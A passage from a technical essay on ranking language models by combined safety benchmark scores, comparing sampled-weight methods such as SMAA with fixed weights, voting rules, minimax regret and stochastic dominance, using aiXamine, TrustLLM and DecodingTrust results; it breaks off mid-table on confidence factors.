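The 68% is also probably too low. The even distribution's reported accuracy falls as the number of questions rises, reaching 1.7% when the person has compared 25 of the 28 pairs. The remaining pairs should be the easiest, and a coin toss would get half of them right. The figures for up to nineteen questions roughly fit a calculation that assumes the even distribution correctly predicted every pair the person was asked about, then subtracts all those pairs from its correct total. If the figures were calculated this way, the even distribution agreed with the simulated person on about 72% of all 28 pairs.

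A second measure, the average error in pairwise winning shares, does not have this problem. It was 0.15 for the new method and 0.36 for the even distribution. The method does seem to learn a lot from four answers, at least from simulated people who apply a weighted sum without error. An organisation that can get its stakeholders to answer four questions therefore has a good reason to ask them.

### Is an even distribution arbitrary?

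Critics can object that not knowing the weights is different from knowing that they are all equally likely. Arcidiacono and colleagues similarly say that the sampled weight vectors need not all have the same probability.

The objection is right about the percentages, which change with the units and the number of columns. As a convention, though, the even distribution is simple and anyone can reproduce it, and an analyst can't tune it to favour a particular model once the columns and scales are fixed. These advantages make it a reasonable starting point but don't justify reporting it alone.

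One response is to report results under several weight distributions. Saint-Hilary and Cadour vary the Dirichlet parameters as part of their method. In the example, C wins at most 6% of the time under any of the six Dirichlet distributions with equal parameters, so its weak position doesn't depend on which of them is used. A leads under five of the six and loses to B only when almost every person cares about just one criterion. Readers can accept A's lead unless they think most residents and staff are like that.

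Another reply avoids probability distributions over the weights, so nobody can dispute the result by proposing a different distribution. One model is necessarily preferred to another if it scores at least as high under every weight vector that fits the stakeholders' statements, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one. If stakeholders have made no statements, a necessary preference in practice means dominance, and none of the three models dominates another. If they agree that jailbreak robustness should have at least 21% of the weight, A is necessarily preferred to B. If they agree on the first ordering in the table, every preference in the ranking A, C, B is necessary.

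However, this approach often can't rank any model above another. Under the service manager's ordering, every model is possibly preferred to every other, and only the sampled shares distinguish the models, with 52.9% for A and 18.5% for B. An analyst can therefore report the necessary preferences first, since they hold under any distribution, and then give the shares under several distributions for the unresolved comparisons.

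## How the results compare with fixed weights and other rules

Sampling weights takes more work than choosing one set, and people easily misread the percentages it produces. An organisation could instead fix the weights or use another rule that gives a single ranking. In the running example, nearly every rule ranks A first, but the rankings of B and C differ between rules.

### Equal weights

Equal weights can predict outcomes well despite their simplicity. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies that predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades or a psychiatric diagnosis, from several scores. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated at 0.19 with teaching staff's ratings of them a few years later. A formula combining three scores, with weights fitted to half the students and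 tested on the rest, reached 0.38. The same three scores with equal weights reached 0.48.

Dawes also describes an experiment much like SMAA. For each of several prediction problems, he and a colleague, Corrigan, drew 10,000 sets of random weights, constrained only so that each variable counted in the right direction. Equal weights predicted better than the average random set for every problem. For first-year grades, the correlation was 0.60 with equal weights and averaged 0.51 with random weights.

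Simple weights do well partly because moderate changes to the weights often barely change the predictions. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. The totals agree less when the criteria are negatively correlated. In aiXamine, jailbreak robustness and benign requests have a correlation of −0.39, which lowers the correlation between the totals to 0.60. Weights therefore matter more for safety scores than for exam results.

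The more basic limitation is that all these studies had a right answer to predict, whereas the data protection officer and the service manager disagree about what matters.

Dawes gives one example of people who disagreed about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers could not agree on weights for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all three, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

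The case is a good argument for separating facts from values, but a weaker one for equal weights. The new bullet dominated the old one, so no choice of weights could have favoured the old. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave about two-thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single criterion.

### Weights from experts and from data

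The main advantage of expert weights is accountability, because a named person or committee states how much each criterion counts and anyone who disagrees knows whom to challenge. Stating the weights also makes the experts more consistent. Dawes reports that a formula fitted to a person's own judgements usually predicts better than the person does. When 80 University of Illinois students predicted other students' grades, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, compared with 0.50 for formulas fitted to their predictions.

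The weakness is that different experts, or the same experts thinking of a different use, give different weights. Deniz and colleagues wrote weights for five uses, drawing on regulatory and operational guidelines, and reranked the 15 models with the highest overall scores:

| Weights on the nine aiXamine criteria | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Healthcare | 1 | 3 | 2 |
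| Code assistant | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Customer chatbot | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Content moderation | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Research | 5 | 1 | 3 |

An enquiry service is closest to the customer chatbot. The chatbot's weights emphasise fairness, few needless refusals and robustness to unusual wording, but not privacy, so the data protection officer would probably reject them. A leads for healthcare by only 0.4 points, and a slightly different reading of the same guidelines could put C first.

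An organisation might avoid these arguments by fitting the weights that best predict harm from the test scores, but it would need records of harm from many deployed models. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable to outperform equal ones. With nine criteria, that means 135 to 180 deployed models, and aiXamine tested only 121.

Other methods need no outcome and give more weight to criteria on which the candidates differ more. In the example, weights proportional to the standard deviations would be 0.60 for jailbreak robustness, 0.26 for privacy and 0.14 for benign requests. These weights depend on which models are on the shortlist rather than on priorities anyone chose, so a new candidate would change them.

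*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* objects to fixing weights when several sets fit the preferences people have stated, and calls the choice of one set "arbitrary and meaningless to some extent". This objection is fair if nobody has the authority to choose, but less convincing if a committee has that authority and gives its reasons. An analyst who samples weights also makes arbitrary choices of scale and distribution.

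### Averaging over the samples brings back fixed weights

Suppose an analyst samples thousands of weight vectors but, instead of counting ranks, averages each model's weighted sum over all of them. The model's scores are the same in every draw, so they can come outside the average:

average of (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ)

= (average of *w*₁)*s*₁ + … + (average of *w*ₙ)*s*ₙ

A model's average score is therefore its score at the average weights. In the five draws that illustrated the algorithm earlier, the weights average 0.312, 0.290 and 0.398. A's weighted sum at those weights is 86.3, which is also the average of its five separate sums.

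When the analyst samples weights evenly, every criterion has the same average weight, so the average scores equal the equal-weight scores. The same is true of every Dirichlet distribution with equal parameters. Changing their shared value raised A's first-rank acceptability from 33% to 100%, but it would not have changed any model's average score.

Sampling weights evenly thus differs from equal weighting only because SMAA counts ranks and ignores the margins between scores. Whether it is better to average scores or count ranks depends on whose gains should count for more. If one simulated person would lose 40 points and nine would each gain 4, the one outweighs the nine under averaging, but the nine prevail when ranks are counted because each person gets one vote.

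### Sampled weights as voters

Choosing the model that ranks first under the most sampled weight vectors is plurality voting, with each weight vector as a voter. B ranks first far more often than C, yet C beats B in 54.9% of the weight space.

The known fault of plurality voting is that similar candidates take votes from each other. A and C both do well on jailbreak robustness, so they do well under many of the same weight vectors, and A is usually the stronger of the two. C ranks above B under 54.9% of all weight vectors, but most of these, 50.1% of the total, put A first. Counting only first places ignores C's lead over B in those cases. Someone could also manipulate the result by adding a copy of a candidate to split its votes.

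*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applies eight voting rules to benchmarks, but its voters are the benchmark tasks, with one vote each. If the three criteria in the example voted this way, B would win because it scores best on two of them. B's 12.1-point lead over A on benign requests would count as much as A's 47.1-point lead on jailbreak robustness.

### Reducing the ranks to one ranking

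Pelegrina and Pelissari describe two ways to turn a full table of rank acceptabilities into a single ranking. The first is the expected rank, the average position a model takes over all the draws:

expected rank of *i* = 1 × *b*(*i*, 1) + 2 × *b*(*i*, 2) + … + *m* × *b*(*i*, *m*)

Here *m* is the number of models. A's expected rank is 0.593 + 2 × 0.292 + 3 × 0.115, or 1.52. Ranking models by expected rank gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives the last-placed candidate 0 points, the second-to-last 1 point, and so on.

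The second is the maximum acceptability ranking, which *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information* (Vetschera, 2014) sets up as an assignment problem. Each model gets one rank, no two models share a rank, and the best assignment has the highest total acceptability. The order A, C, B has a total of 59.3 + 60.5 + 53.8 = 173.6, and the next best order, B, C, A, has a total of 107.9.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
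|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (equal weights) | 86.5 | 79.0 | 82.5 | A, C, B |
| Share of first places | 59.3% | 35.9% | 4.8% | A, B, C |
| Expected rank | 1.52 | 2.18 | 2.30 | A, B, C |
| Share of last places, fewest best | 11.5% | 53.8% | 34.7% | A, C, B |
| Rivals beaten in most draws | 2 | 0 | 1 | A, C, B |
| Maximum acceptability ranking | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | A, C, B |

B has a better expected rank than C even though C beats B in most of the weight space. A model's expected rank equals 1 plus the sum of the shares of the weight space in which each rival beats it, so results against A also count. B beats A in 37.0% of the weight space and C beats A in only 15.1%, a difference that outweighs C's lead over B.

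Removing A reverses the order of B and C under this rule, giving C an expected rank of 1.45 and B 1.55. Such reversals also occur on real benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on each of 57 exam subjects by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. In 44 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two others. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias also found a significant number of reversals when groups made decisions from incomplete preferences.

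If the weights and the scale are both fixed, adding a model cannot change the order of two others. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and added the other 28 one at a time. The order of the first two never changed under a plain average, but it changed 5.3 times on average under plurality and 8.0 times under the Borda count.

Comparing models in pairs avoids some of this, but the results may not form a ranking. Take three invented models, X, Y and Z, with scores of (100, 0, 50), (50, 100, 0) and (0, 50, 100). X beats Y whenever the second criterion has less than a third of the weight, which happens in 55.6% of the weight space. Y beats Z and Z beats X in equally large shares of the space, so the three results form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues counted each metric as a vote and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

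No voting rule can remove every such fault. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following: always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, make the order of two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two, and avoid giving one voter all the power. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed weighted sum, because the sum uses the sizes of the differences as well as the ranks. Gordienko and colleagues get around the theorem another way, by showing that majority voting works well when the voters' rankings have enough structure. The rankings have such structure, for example, when the models can be lined up so that each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it.

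The choice among ranking rules may matter less than these faults suggest. Vetschera generated thousands of artificial decisions with known true weights, gave each method some pairwise preferences, and measured how well it recovered the true ranking. Averaged over all the problems, the best and worst methods differed by about 0.02 in rank correlation. Narrowing the possible weights from the whole weight space to almost a single point raised the correlation by about 0.35. An analyst worried about the rule would usually do better to ask stakeholders another question, although Vetschera found that an extra answer quite often made the ranking worse. That comparison did not include the expected rank.

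### Limiting the largest loss

Minimax regret picks the model whose largest regret across the possible weight vectors is smallest. A model's regret at a weight vector is the number of points by which it trails the best model there. The rule doesn't take into account how often a model scores highest, so it needs a set of possible weights but no probability distribution over them.

The largest regret is easy to find. The gap between two models' weighted sums is a weighted average of their gaps on the separate criteria, so it can never exceed the largest of those. Only the corners of the weight space need checking:

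| Points behind the best model | Jailbreak robustness | Privacy | Benign requests | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 12.4 |
| B | 47.1 | 0 | 0 | 47.1 |
| C | 8.3 | 21.7 | 6.5 | 21.7 |

A comes first again, and B comes last by a wide margin. But if everyone accepts the service manager's ordering of the criteria, with benign requests first and privacy last, the largest losses become 6.5 points for C, 12.1 for A and 17.5 for B. C is then the safest choice, although it comes first in only 28.7% of the draws that fit the ordering, about half as often as A.

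The usual criticism of minimax regret is that it gives extreme weights too much influence. The 12.4 and 21.7 points are losses for someone who puts all the weight on privacy, and perhaps no such person exists. Agreeing on limits for the weights beforehand solves much of this problem. Averaging the regrets would not help, because it ranks the models exactly as their average scores do.

A simpler rule judges each model by its worst criterion, which gives A 78.7, C 69.4 and B 51.4. Rofin and colleagues call this principle egalitarian, in contrast to the utilitarian principle behind adding up scores. It makes sense when an attacker can look for a system's weakest point, but a single hard test can decide the result. With all nine aiXamine criteria, A's worst score is 61.6, on adversarial robustness, and C's is 68.8, on fairness, so C wins. It is doubtful whether 61.6 on one test is really worse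 than 68.8 on the other. Among these three models, minimax regret still picks A when all nine criteria count, with the same largest loss of 12.4.

Both rules need meaningful scales. With min-max scaling, the three models would tie under both rules, because each is the worst on one criterion and would have a worst score of 0 and a largest loss of 1.

### Balanced models that can never win

A weighted sum can keep a balanced model from ever ranking first, no matter how many weights are sampled. Suppose three models score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on two criteria. Neither of the first two dominates the third, which beats each of them by 45 points on one criterion. If the first criterion has weight *w*, the weighted sums are 100*w*, 100(1 − *w*) and 45. One of the first two sums is always at least 50, so the third model never ranks first and its first-rank acceptability is zero.

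Many people would still choose the balanced model, because a model that fails completely on privacy or on jailbreaks may be unusable. Minimax regret selects the balanced model because its largest loss is 55, compared with 100 for the others. The worst-criterion rule also selects it, because its worst score is 45, compared with 0 for the others. It would also be the only candidate left under a minimum standard of 40 on each criterion.

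The weighted sum can be defended. Sending half of all requests to each of the two lopsided models would average 50 on both criteria, which is better than the balanced model's 45. The balanced model is therefore the worse option if harm is proportional to the number of failures, but not if one total failure ruins the deployment.

aiXamine contains real cases. On jailbreak robustness and benign requests, Qwen3.5-27B scores 99.5 and 79.6, Gemini 3 Flash scores 70.3 and 94.4, and Grok 4.1 Fast scores 78.1 and 88.2. None of the three dominates another, but Grok never has the highest weighted sum. It comes closest when jailbreak robustness has about a third of the weight, and then trails by 1.5 points. In this case the blind spot costs little, since Qwen also has the smallest largest loss and the best worst score. An analyst can check any model with a first-rank acceptability of zero in the same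 way before dropping it.

### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance compares the whole spread of models' results instead of their averages. One model has first-order dominance over another if, for every possible score, it is no more likely to fall below that score. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer that model. Second-order dominance is easier to achieve, because it only requires the model's average over its worst 5% of outputs, its worst 10%, and every other such share to be at least as good as the other model's. Anyone who also dislikes risk should then prefer that model.

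*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) applied both tests to 5,000 outputs scored by eight metrics. Flan-T5, an older model, came close to last in nearly every ranking, but sixth in the ranking by how often each model outscored the others, because that method does not capture rare, very bad answers. The paper's approach still has the weighting problem, because it merges the eight metrics into one number per output before testing.

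In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) keep the metrics separate. One model dominates another if their outputs can be paired so that the first model's output is at least as good on every metric in every pair. Such a pairing is rare, so the researchers measure how far the best possible pairing falls short, on a scale from 0 to 1, and test whether the shortfall is small enough to ignore. This still requires a judgement about how much shortfall to tolerate, but not about weights.

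*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* proposes keeping every option that no other strictly dominates, rather than naming a single winner. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* to compare human writing with five ways of generating text from one model. It let them combine an automatic score, for which the size of differences is meaningful, with human ratings, for which only the order is. They concluded that human writing was at least competitive with all five. Their test also shows what share of the prompts could come from another source before the conclusion fails.

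In the running example, these tests would not rank any of A, B and C above another, because dominance across all the criteria requires an average at least as high on every one. The tests also need a score on every metric for every output, but aiXamine uses different prompts for jailbreaks, privacy and benign requests. They are most useful for eliminating candidates when an organisation has scored the same answers on several metrics.

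### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on what the organisation needs from the ranking:

| What the organisation needs | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| A decision that one responsible body can explain and defend | Expert weights, or equal weights if the body sees no reason to favour any criterion |
| A forecast of a measurable harm, with records from many deployments | Weights fitted to data |
| An idea of which priorities suit which model, or a choice for departments that can each pick their own | First-rank acceptability and central weights |
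| A compromise from a settled list, with one vote per set of priorities | Expected rank |
| A position for every model on the list | Maximum acceptability ranking |
| A choice between two finalists | Pairwise winning share, with the average margin beside it |
| Protection against a large mistake about the weights | Minimax regret |
| Protection against attackers who look for the weakest point | Worst-criterion score, or minimum standards |
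| A shorter list without any weights | Stochastic dominance |

An organisation should choose the rule before it sees the results, as it does with minimum standards, and should recalculate whenever the list of models changes. For example, if it picks A and wants a reserve in case A becomes unavailable, it should compare the other models with A removed. C then beats B on expected rank, share of first places, average score, largest loss (21.7 points against 38.8) and worst criterion, even though the first two seem to favour B when A is included.

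## What happened when language models were ranked with sampled weights

Two studies have applied sampled weights to the safety scores of language models. Steinle, a researcher at the American non-profit MITRE, used scores from two older test suites, and Deniz and colleagues used their own aiXamine scores. In both studies, the researchers chose the weights or generated them by computer. They did not ask stakeholders for their weights or follow an organisation through a real choice. The results therefore show how much rankings depend on the weights, but not whether sampling weights leads to better decisions.

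### Preference sampling on two test suites

Steinle calls the method preference sampling and reports one index, the share of samples in which a model ranks first, as the model's "trustworthiness" score. Steinle applied the method first to ratings from TrustLLM, which covers 21 models and rates them on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, and then to ratings from DecodingTrust, which covers eight models and eight characteristics.

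With even sampling, GPT-4 led TrustLLM with about 45% of first places and Llama 2 led DecodingTrust with 56.3%. Plain averages put the same two models first, so sampling did not change either leader. It changed the order behind them a great deal, as these TrustLLM results show:

| Model | Average score | Rank by average, of 21 | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 1 | 44.9% |
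| Ernie | 75.1 | 2 | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.2 | 3 | 18.9% |
| Mixtral | 65.3 | 6 | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 11 | 13.2% |
| Open-Assistant 12B | 40.9 | 17 | 9.8% |

Each of the five models that ranked first under any of the sampled weights has the best score on at least one characteristic. Open-Assistant has the best fairness score but the lowest scores of all 21 models on truthfulness and machine ethics. A minimum standard for truthfulness would have removed it before the sampling.

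Ernie's zero results partly from how Steinle combined the scores. TrustLLM's characteristics have sub-characteristics, so Steinle sampled weights in two stages. The first stage sampled 10,000 sets of weights within each characteristic and used each model's share of first places as its score for that characteristic. The second stage sampled weights across the six characteristics and applied them to those shares. The first stage turned small leads into very large ones. On machine ethics, Mixtral averages 88.9 and GLM-4 averages 87.4, but Mixtral took 84.9% of the first places and GLM-4 took 1.5%. Ernie's average scores are 14.2 points behind GPT-4's on truthfulness and 8.0 behind Llama 2 13B's on privacy, but its first-place shares were 53.5 and 33.7 points behind theirs.

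If the analyst averages the sub-characteristics instead, Ernie ranks first for stakeholders who weight safety and privacy equally, with a score of 72.7 to Llama 2 13B's 71.2. An organisation that groups its criteria should therefore carry every model's score from one stage to the next, rather than only recording which model came first.

### How the leader changed with the priorities

Steinle then raised the Dirichlet parameter for privacy, which increases its average weight, and left the other parameters at 1. On TrustLLM the leader changed at the first step:

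| Parameter for privacy | Average weight on privacy | Leader | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | GPT-4 | 44.8% |
| 2 | 0.29 | Llama 2 | 44.0% |
| 3 | 0.38 | Llama 2 | 64.4% |
| 5 | 0.50 | Llama 2 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.67 | Llama 2 | 99.3% |

The bottom row was predictable, because enough weight on one criterion always favours the model that scores best on it. The second row is more useful to a buyer, because raising the average weight on privacy by only about 0.12 was enough for Llama 2 to replace GPT-4. A buyer who cares somewhat more about privacy than about the other characteristics therefore has reason to consider Llama 2.

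Steinle acknowledges that someone who cares about a single characteristic does not need sampling, so the study also tried combinations. When robustness and privacy both received extra weight, GPT-4 led TrustLLM with 59.8% and Llama 2 led DecodingTrust with 50.7%. When fairness also received extra weight, Llama 2 led both suites, with 52.7% on TrustLLM and 89.9% on DecodingTrust. The suites compared different models, and DecodingTrust included GPT-3.5, which may have taken first places from GPT-4.

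Both suites favoured Llama 2 when privacy had the most weight, and Steinle treats this as agreement between them. But the two results are for different models, the 7B version of Llama 2 on DecodingTrust and the 13B version on TrustLLM. TrustLLM also tested the 7B version, which scored 57.5 on privacy, against 84.1 for the 13B version, and never came first.

Preference sampling always identifies a leader. Steinle considers this its main advantage over removing dominated models, which left 11 of the 21 candidates in TrustLLM and seven of the eight in DecodingTrust. Fixed weights also identify a leader, but sampling shows how contested first place is through the share of draws in which each model ranks first. That share doesn't show the margins, however. For example, one set of weights in the paper puts 20% on each of DecodingTrust's three robustness characteristics and 8% on each of the others.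 GPT-4 then scores 71.9 and GPT-3.5 scores 71.8, but a draw of those weights would count as a full win for GPT-4.

### Undominated models that never came first

Many undominated models never ranked first. Steinle ran up to 100 million draws, and still only five models ever came first on TrustLLM and four on DecodingTrust. Steinle concludes that the remaining undominated models should not be classified as trustworthy, because only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences would favour them. The paper also states that the set of winners converges to the set of undominated models as the number of draws grows.

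The second statement is not true in general, because a weighted sum can exclude an undominated model whatever the weights, as it does Grok 4.1 Fast on two of the aiXamine criteria. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) explains that no positive weights can put an option first if a mixture of other options dominates it. Specialists call undominated options that no weighted sum can select "unsupported", a term that *ParetoChat* (2026) explains in its summary of methods for combining objectives.

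Vicuna 7B is an example from DecodingTrust. Neither GPT-3.5 nor Llama 2 7B dominates it, but the average of the two beats it on all eight characteristics:

| Characteristic | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Average of the two | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 28.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 81.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 56.7 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 52.2 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar text | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 59.1 |
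| Robustness to misleading examples | 81.3 | 55.5 | 68.4 | 58.0 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 97.4 | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| Machine ethics | 86.4 | 40.6 | 63.5 | 48.2 |
| Fairness | 77.6 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 85.5 |

Vicuna's weighted sum is lower than the average of the other two models' sums under any weights. At least one of them therefore always scores higher, so Vicuna would never rank first, however many sets of weights were drawn.

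The other six undominated models on DecodingTrust can each come first under some weights. RedPajama, for example, comes first when fairness has 60% of the weight and robustness to misleading examples has 40%, though it leads MPT 7B by less than 0.1 points. Only four of the six came first in the sample, and for the other two Steinle is right that more draws would eventually include weights that put them first.

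The comparison of five winners with 11 undominated models on TrustLLM mixes two sets of scores. The 11 are undominated when the sub-characteristics are averaged, while the five winners came from two-stage sampling. On the averaged scores, eight of the 11 can come first, including Ernie, GLM-4 and Mistral 7B. On the two-stage scores, only the five can, however many weights are sampled. For example, a mixture of 25% GPT-4, 50% Llama 2 13B and 25% Llama 3 8B beats Ernie on all six characteristics on the two-stage scores. Whether a model can come first therefore depends on how the analyst handles the sub-characteristics.

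The paper's first conclusion, that models without first places are not trustworthy, doesn't follow either. A model's share depends on its rivals, so GPT-4 could lose all its first places to a slightly better newcomer without its answers getting any worse. The shares also conflict with the averages, most clearly where Open-Assistant has a positive share and Ernie has none despite its higher average. Steinle accepts that the scores are comparative and that the method may penalise models that often come second, and proposes both as subjects for further research. The full table of rank acceptabilities from SMAA-2 already deals with the second problem.

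### Six sets of priorities for the same 15 models

Deniz and colleagues had newer models and many more of them. Their equal-weight ranking of the top 15 models and their five rankings for particular uses had four different leaders between them:

| Weights | First | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | C | 81.8 |
| Healthcare | A | 81.6 |
| Code assistant | C | 82.2 |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.5 |
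| Content moderation | C | 86.0 |
| Research | B | 80.3 |

B (GPT-4o) changed rank more than any other model, from first under the research weights to 14th under the code assistant weights. The research weights emphasise privacy, where B has the best score in the study, and the code assistant weights emphasise code security and resistance to attacks, where it is weak. Its weighted sum fell by only 7.2 points, from 80.3 to 73.1, but that was enough to move it so far because only 6.8 points separate the top and bottom of the 15 models under equal weights.

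A model's best and worst ranks were 6.2 places apart on average, and eight of the 15 models moved by more than five places. The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.455 between the rankings from two sets of weights, so an average of 27% of the pairs changed order.

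A low tau does not show whether the changes in ranking matter. The ordinary version of tau counts a swap of the last two places and a swap of the first two as one reversed pair each, although a change of leader is very different, as *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) points out. The paper proposes giving each alternative ranking partial credit according to its distance from the published one, using a distance the user defines. A buyer who will deploy one model can set the distance to zero when the leader is the same and to infinity otherwise. The measure is then the share of weights under which the published leader stays first. C stays first under three of aiXamine's six sets of weights.

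A stable rank does not mean a model is good, as Chen and Jagadish also stress. C and Grok 4 had the two most stable ranks in aiXamine, but C was always in the top three and Grok 4 was always between 10th and 12th.

The 27% figure applies only to these six sets of weights. Deniz and colleagues call their weights "one reasonable instantiation", and no hospital or software company stated them. Two sets of weights from people in the same organisation might differ less or more than these do.

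### Ten thousand random sets of priorities

To check that the instability was not specific to their own weights, Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights evenly over all nine criteria. Eight models came first at least once. The four with the highest equal-weight scores (C, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and A) accounted for 82% of the first places. On average, the top five under random weights included only 67% of the equal-weight top five, or between three and four models.

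Kendall's tau between the equal-weight ranking and a ranking with randomly sampled weights averaged 0.775, so about 11% of pairs changed order. This is much higher than the 0.455 for the chosen sets of weights, but the two figures are not comparable. The 0.775 covers all the models, including many weak ones that rank below the strong ones under almost any weights, whereas the 0.455 covers only the 15 best. The 0.775 also measures agreement with equal weights, which lie at the centre of the weight space, whereas the 0.455 compares the chosen sets with one another. Weights drawn uniformly over nine criteria are seldom far from that centre.

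The researchers conclude that the coarse tiers are stable and the order within them is not. That is a fair reading for a buyer who cares about all nine criteria. For one who doesn't, the published scores allow a direct check. The pairwise winning shares of A, B and C under even sampling can be calculated exactly, both for the three criteria of the running example and for all nine:

| Comparison | Three criteria | Nine criteria |
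|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 63.0% | 57.6% |
| A beats C | 84.9% | 18.9% |
| C beats B | 54.9% | 80.8% |

C is ahead of A on five of the six extra criteria, including code security, which does not matter to an enquiry service. Adding the six criteria turns A's large advantage over C into an equally large disadvantage. The choice of criteria affected this pair more than most disagreements about weights would, and sampling weights over the full list would not have revealed this effect.

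### What central weights would have added

Deniz and colleagues did not report central weights, so readers learn that eight models can come first but not which buyers should choose which model. With central weights for all eight, a buyer could find the set closest to their organisation's priorities and start with the corresponding model.

Comparing B and C on the nine criteria shows roughly what the list would contain. When weights are drawn evenly, each criterion has an average weight of 0.11. Among the draws in which B beats C, the average weight is 0.23 for privacy and 0.04 for jailbreak robustness. B therefore suits an organisation that handles sensitive information and expects few attacks, perhaps because only its own staff can use the model. C beats B in 80.8% of all draws, but that figure would be irrelevant to such an organisation.

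Central weights would also have provided a test of the weight sets written for particular uses. A's narrow lead of 0.4 points in healthcare would be easier to trust if the healthcare weights were close to A's central weights than if they were near the edge of the region where A ranks first. Each model's central weights should appear with the number of draws in which it ranked first, because an average of only ten draws, for example, is unreliable.

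### Country indices, safety judges and medical images

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) also applies SMAA, in this case to the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise ranks 62 countries by their progress in AI. The index scores each country on seven criteria, with weights ranging from 0.04 for government strategy to 0.26 for research. When the researchers moved 0.01 of the weight from operating environment to infrastructure, Canada and South Korea swapped fifth and sixth places.

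The researchers then sampled weights and ranked the countries by their pairwise winning shares. The United States and China stayed first and second, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh. When the sampled weights had to follow Tortoise's order of importance, the United Kingdom was fourth again, so its position depends on accepting that order. The researchers drew each weight separately between 0 and 1, a shortcut that favours balanced priorities, so the first ranking is not quite what sampling all combinations of weights evenly would give.

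Campello and colleagues argue that their ranking is more robust than Tortoise's because it is closer to the sampled rankings. With no restriction on the weights, the typical share of reversed pairs was about 10% for their ranking and 25% for Tortoise's. But they built their ranking from the same sample, so it was almost bound to be closer. The comparison does not show that their ranking measures progress in AI better.

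Other researchers use random weights only to check a ranking they have already made. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) ranks four language models used as automated safety judges on three measures of unreliability, and checks the ranking with 2,000 sets of weights drawn uniformly at random. The order of the bottom two, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, depended on how to count Gemini's replies that the scoring software couldn't read. Gemini came last if all of them counted against it, while DeepSeek came last under most weights if none did. Sampling weights under only one of these rules would have made the order look settled.

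A ranking can also hold under nearly all sampled weights when the evidence for it is weak. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, combined models that classify images of cervical cells and compared the combinations on eight measures. The same pair of models ranked first under 96.8% of 5,000 random sets of weights, but its improvement over the best single model was not statistically significant on any measure. The sampling varied the weight on each measure but treated the scores as exact, so the 96.8% does not reflect uncertainty in the scores.

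## Errors in the scores and disagreement between benchmarks

So far, the percentages for A, B and C have been calculated as if their test scores were exact. If a fault in the testing raised one model's score on every criterion, that model would come first under more sets of weights, and its lead would look more secure.

### The confidence factor

The confidence factor is the probability that a model really comes first at its own central weights, given the errors in the scores. Lahdelma and colleagues included it in the first version of SMAA. Tervonen writes it as an integral over possible score tables ξ, each of which contains a score for every model on every criterion:

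confidence factor of *i* = ∫ *f*(ξ) dξ over all ξ in which *i* has the highest weighted sum at *c*(*i*)

Here *f*(ξ) is the probability density of a score table and *c*(*i*) is the model's central weights. If the scores have no errors, the factor is 1 for any model that can come first, because it comes first at its own central weights.

C's central weights are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.69. At those weights C scores 87.3, A scores 86.1 and B scores 83.4, so C leads A by only 1.2 points. Suppose every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The error in C's lead over A then has a standard deviation of

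√(2 × (0.25² + 0.06² + 0.69²)) = 1.04

The 2 is there because both models' scores contain errors. C's lead is about 1.16 standard deviations, which gives a probability of 0.88 that C is really ahead. B is too far behind to affect the result, so C's confidence factor is 0.88. It falls quickly as the errors grow:

| Standard deviation of each score's error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
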